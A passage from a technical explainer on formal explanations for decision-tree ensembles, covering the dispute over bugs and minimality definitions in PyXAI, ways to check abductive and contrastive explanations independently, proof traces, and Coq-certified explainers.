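Finally, the solver may have a bug. If it wrongly reports a counterexample, running the classifier on that input exposes the mistake. This check cannot catch a wrong report that no counterexample exists, because there is no input to run.

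### The PyXAI dispute

PyXAI computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Its developers, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, write in *PyXAI* that using the model itself to generate explanations ensures that they are faithful. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who also develop formal explainers, challenged this claim in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*.

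They read each of PyXAI's outputs as a set of features and tested it against the standard definitions. For an abductive explanation, they checked whether the features were sufficient to guarantee the class and, if so, whether any could be dropped. They sorted the contrastive explanations in a similar way. Some abductive explanations weren't sufficient, and many explanations of both kinds weren't minimal.

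PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They confirmed that PyXAI had handled ties incorrectly in two-class random forests, which led to some incorrect explanations, and they fixed the bug. They thought such cases were infrequent and expected even fewer with more trees. A two-class forest with an odd number of trees can't have a tie.

The developers attributed the failures of minimality, which were much more common, to a difference in definitions. The standard definition fixes features at the instance's values. PyXAI instead searches for a minimal set of the conditions that appear in the trees, such as "age over 5", and uses a domain theory, which is a set of rules for how those conditions are related.

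The example is a forest that decides whether a patient can have a certain medication. It approves patients over 5 who are unvaccinated or no older than 30. The instance is an unvaccinated 25-year-old, who is approved.

Under the standard definition, age is the only AXp, because every 25-year-old gets a yes, vaccinated or not. Age and vaccination together are also sufficient, but vaccination is redundant. The instance meets three of the forest's conditions: over 5, not over 30, and unvaccinated. No single condition guarantees a yes, but two pairs do, "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Both pairs are therefore minimal under PyXAI's definition. But the second pair uses the features age and vaccination, the set that the critics counted as redundant.

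Neither "age 25" nor "over 5 and unvaccinated" is simply a longer version of the other, because they cover different patients:

| Patient | Decision | Age 25 | Over 5, not over 30 | Over 5, unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, vaccinated | yes | covered | covered | |
| 28, vaccinated | yes | | covered | |
| 40, unvaccinated | yes | | | covered |
| 40, vaccinated | no | | | |

The conditions can also reveal a fault that the exact age doesn't. A doctor who knows that children shouldn't have the medication would object to "over 5" but not to "age 25".

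The two definitions also give different contrastive explanations. Under the standard definition, age is the only CXp, so a reader can't tell from it that changing the age to 26 would have no effect. The definition with conditions gives two CXps, one in which the age falls to 5 or below and one in which it rises above 30 and the patient is vaccinated. As with ordinary AXps and CXps, each list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other.

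One minimal explanation can cover more inputs than another. PyXAI's documentation includes a forest for which "A1 > 20" and "A1 > 30" are both minimal explanations of the same decision. No condition can be removed from either, but "A1 > 20" covers every input that "A1 > 30" does, and more. PyXAI therefore also offers explanations chosen for their coverage.

Without the domain theory, a solver treats "over 5" and "over 30" as unrelated. Suppose one tree votes yes for patients aged 5 or under, another votes yes for patients over 30, and a third always votes no. No patient can get two yes votes, but without the theory the solver could allow a patient who is both 5 or under and over 30. PyXAI's developers say that two erroneous contrastive explanations in the critics' paper don't appear when the theory is switched on, "as it should be". Users can apparently get wrong explanations if they leave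 it off.

### What each side established

The critics showed that a published formal explainer had returned explanations without the promised guarantee, and the developers agreed. The difference in definitions doesn't account for these errors. If a set of conditions forces the class, then fixing the features they mention at the instance's values also forces it, because those values meet the conditions. An abductive explanation is therefore wrong under both definitions if fixing its features at those values doesn't force the class.

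The developers showed that an explanation can fail the critics' test of minimality without being an error. Their definition is reasonable, and several of the critics have proposed explanations with wider conditions. Nobody can say how many of the reported failures were bugs without retesting minimality under PyXAI's own definition. A tool's documentation should state which definition it uses, because a reader who expects a minimal set of features could otherwise think vaccination is essential in the example.

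### Checking an explanation independently

An AXp with k features is correct if k + 1 claims hold, one that the features together force the class and k that each feature is needed. A separate solver can test each claim with one query. Showing that a feature is needed doesn't require a solver if there is a known input that gets another class when that feature is free, and the explainer usually finds such an input during its search. In the running example, the search for the AXp {3,4} found one such input for each feature, and anyone can confirm both by running the classifier once on each.

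Only the claim of sufficiency requires proving that no counterexample exists. Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of features is an AXp of a random forest is complete for Dᴾ, a complexity class for problems that combine a question of the form "is there an input?" with one of the form "is there no input?".

For a CXp, one input is enough to show that the class can change, but the solver must prove for each feature in the CXp that holding it fixed would rule out any change of class.

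A second check that uses the same formula adds little, because it will repeat any mistake in the encoding. A better check uses a different solver and an encoding written by someone else. Another easy test is to compare the encoded model's predictions with the original's on thousands of inputs. This would probably have caught the base-score error, but it could miss a rare tie.

### Proof traces

A solver can also output a proof for another program to check. In the running example, the proof that {3,4} is sufficient is short. The clauses for class 0 include "x1 = 0 or x3 = 0" and "x1 = 1 or x4 = 0". With x3 fixed at 1, the first clause forces x1 = 0. The second then forces x4 = 0, which contradicts the fixed value x4 = 1.

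In harder cases, a SAT solver records the clauses it learns in a trace. A separate program can check each clause by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction by unit propagation. This checker can be much simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to search for the proof, although the trace may be very long. A valid trace rules out a solver bug for that query, but the formula may still describe the wrong classifier.

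### Explainers with a proof of correctness

The strongest remedy is to prove that the program itself is correct. Researchers write definitions, programs and proofs in a proof assistant such as Coq, which checks every step.

Sometimes it is enough to verify a small checker instead of the whole tool. *Automated verification of termination certificates* (2012) describes this approach for tools that prove that a computation always ends. The tool, which may have bugs, produces a certificate, and the checker accepts or rejects it. A Coq proof shows that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the computation does end. Coq can then translate the checker into an ordinary OCaml program. A bug in the tool can still cause a certificate to be rejected, but it cannot make the checker accept a false result. The same design would suit explanations, with a proof trace as part of the certificate.

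So far, researchers have certified explainers mainly for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (Hurault and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses Coq to prove that existing algorithms for these classifiers are correct. It also extends the result to a larger family, called stable classifiers, and computes explanations with code extracted from the proofs. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) covers listing explanations for monotonic classifiers.

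The algorithms in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) only run the classifier, so there is no solver or encoding to verify, but someone still has to establish that the classifier is monotonic.

Certified explanation is less advanced for random forests. *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer* is a project by the GitHub user rozlynd to build a Coq-verified explainer that uses machine floating-point numbers. It is unfinished, and the extracted program can only run a forest, not explain its decisions. There seems to be no certified explainer yet for boosted trees or neural networks.

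### Are the heuristic tools safer?

LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchor avoid some of these errors because they run the actual classifier, so they don't have to reproduce how it breaks ties, rounds numbers or stores its base score. Their own code can still have bugs, and a bug in LIME may be harder to notice because a single counterexample can't refute a list of weights.

If a model can be encoded, a solver can check a heuristic explanation the same way it checks a formal one, as XPlainer does. This check also depends on a correct encoding, because an encoding error could lead the solver to approve a bad anchor.
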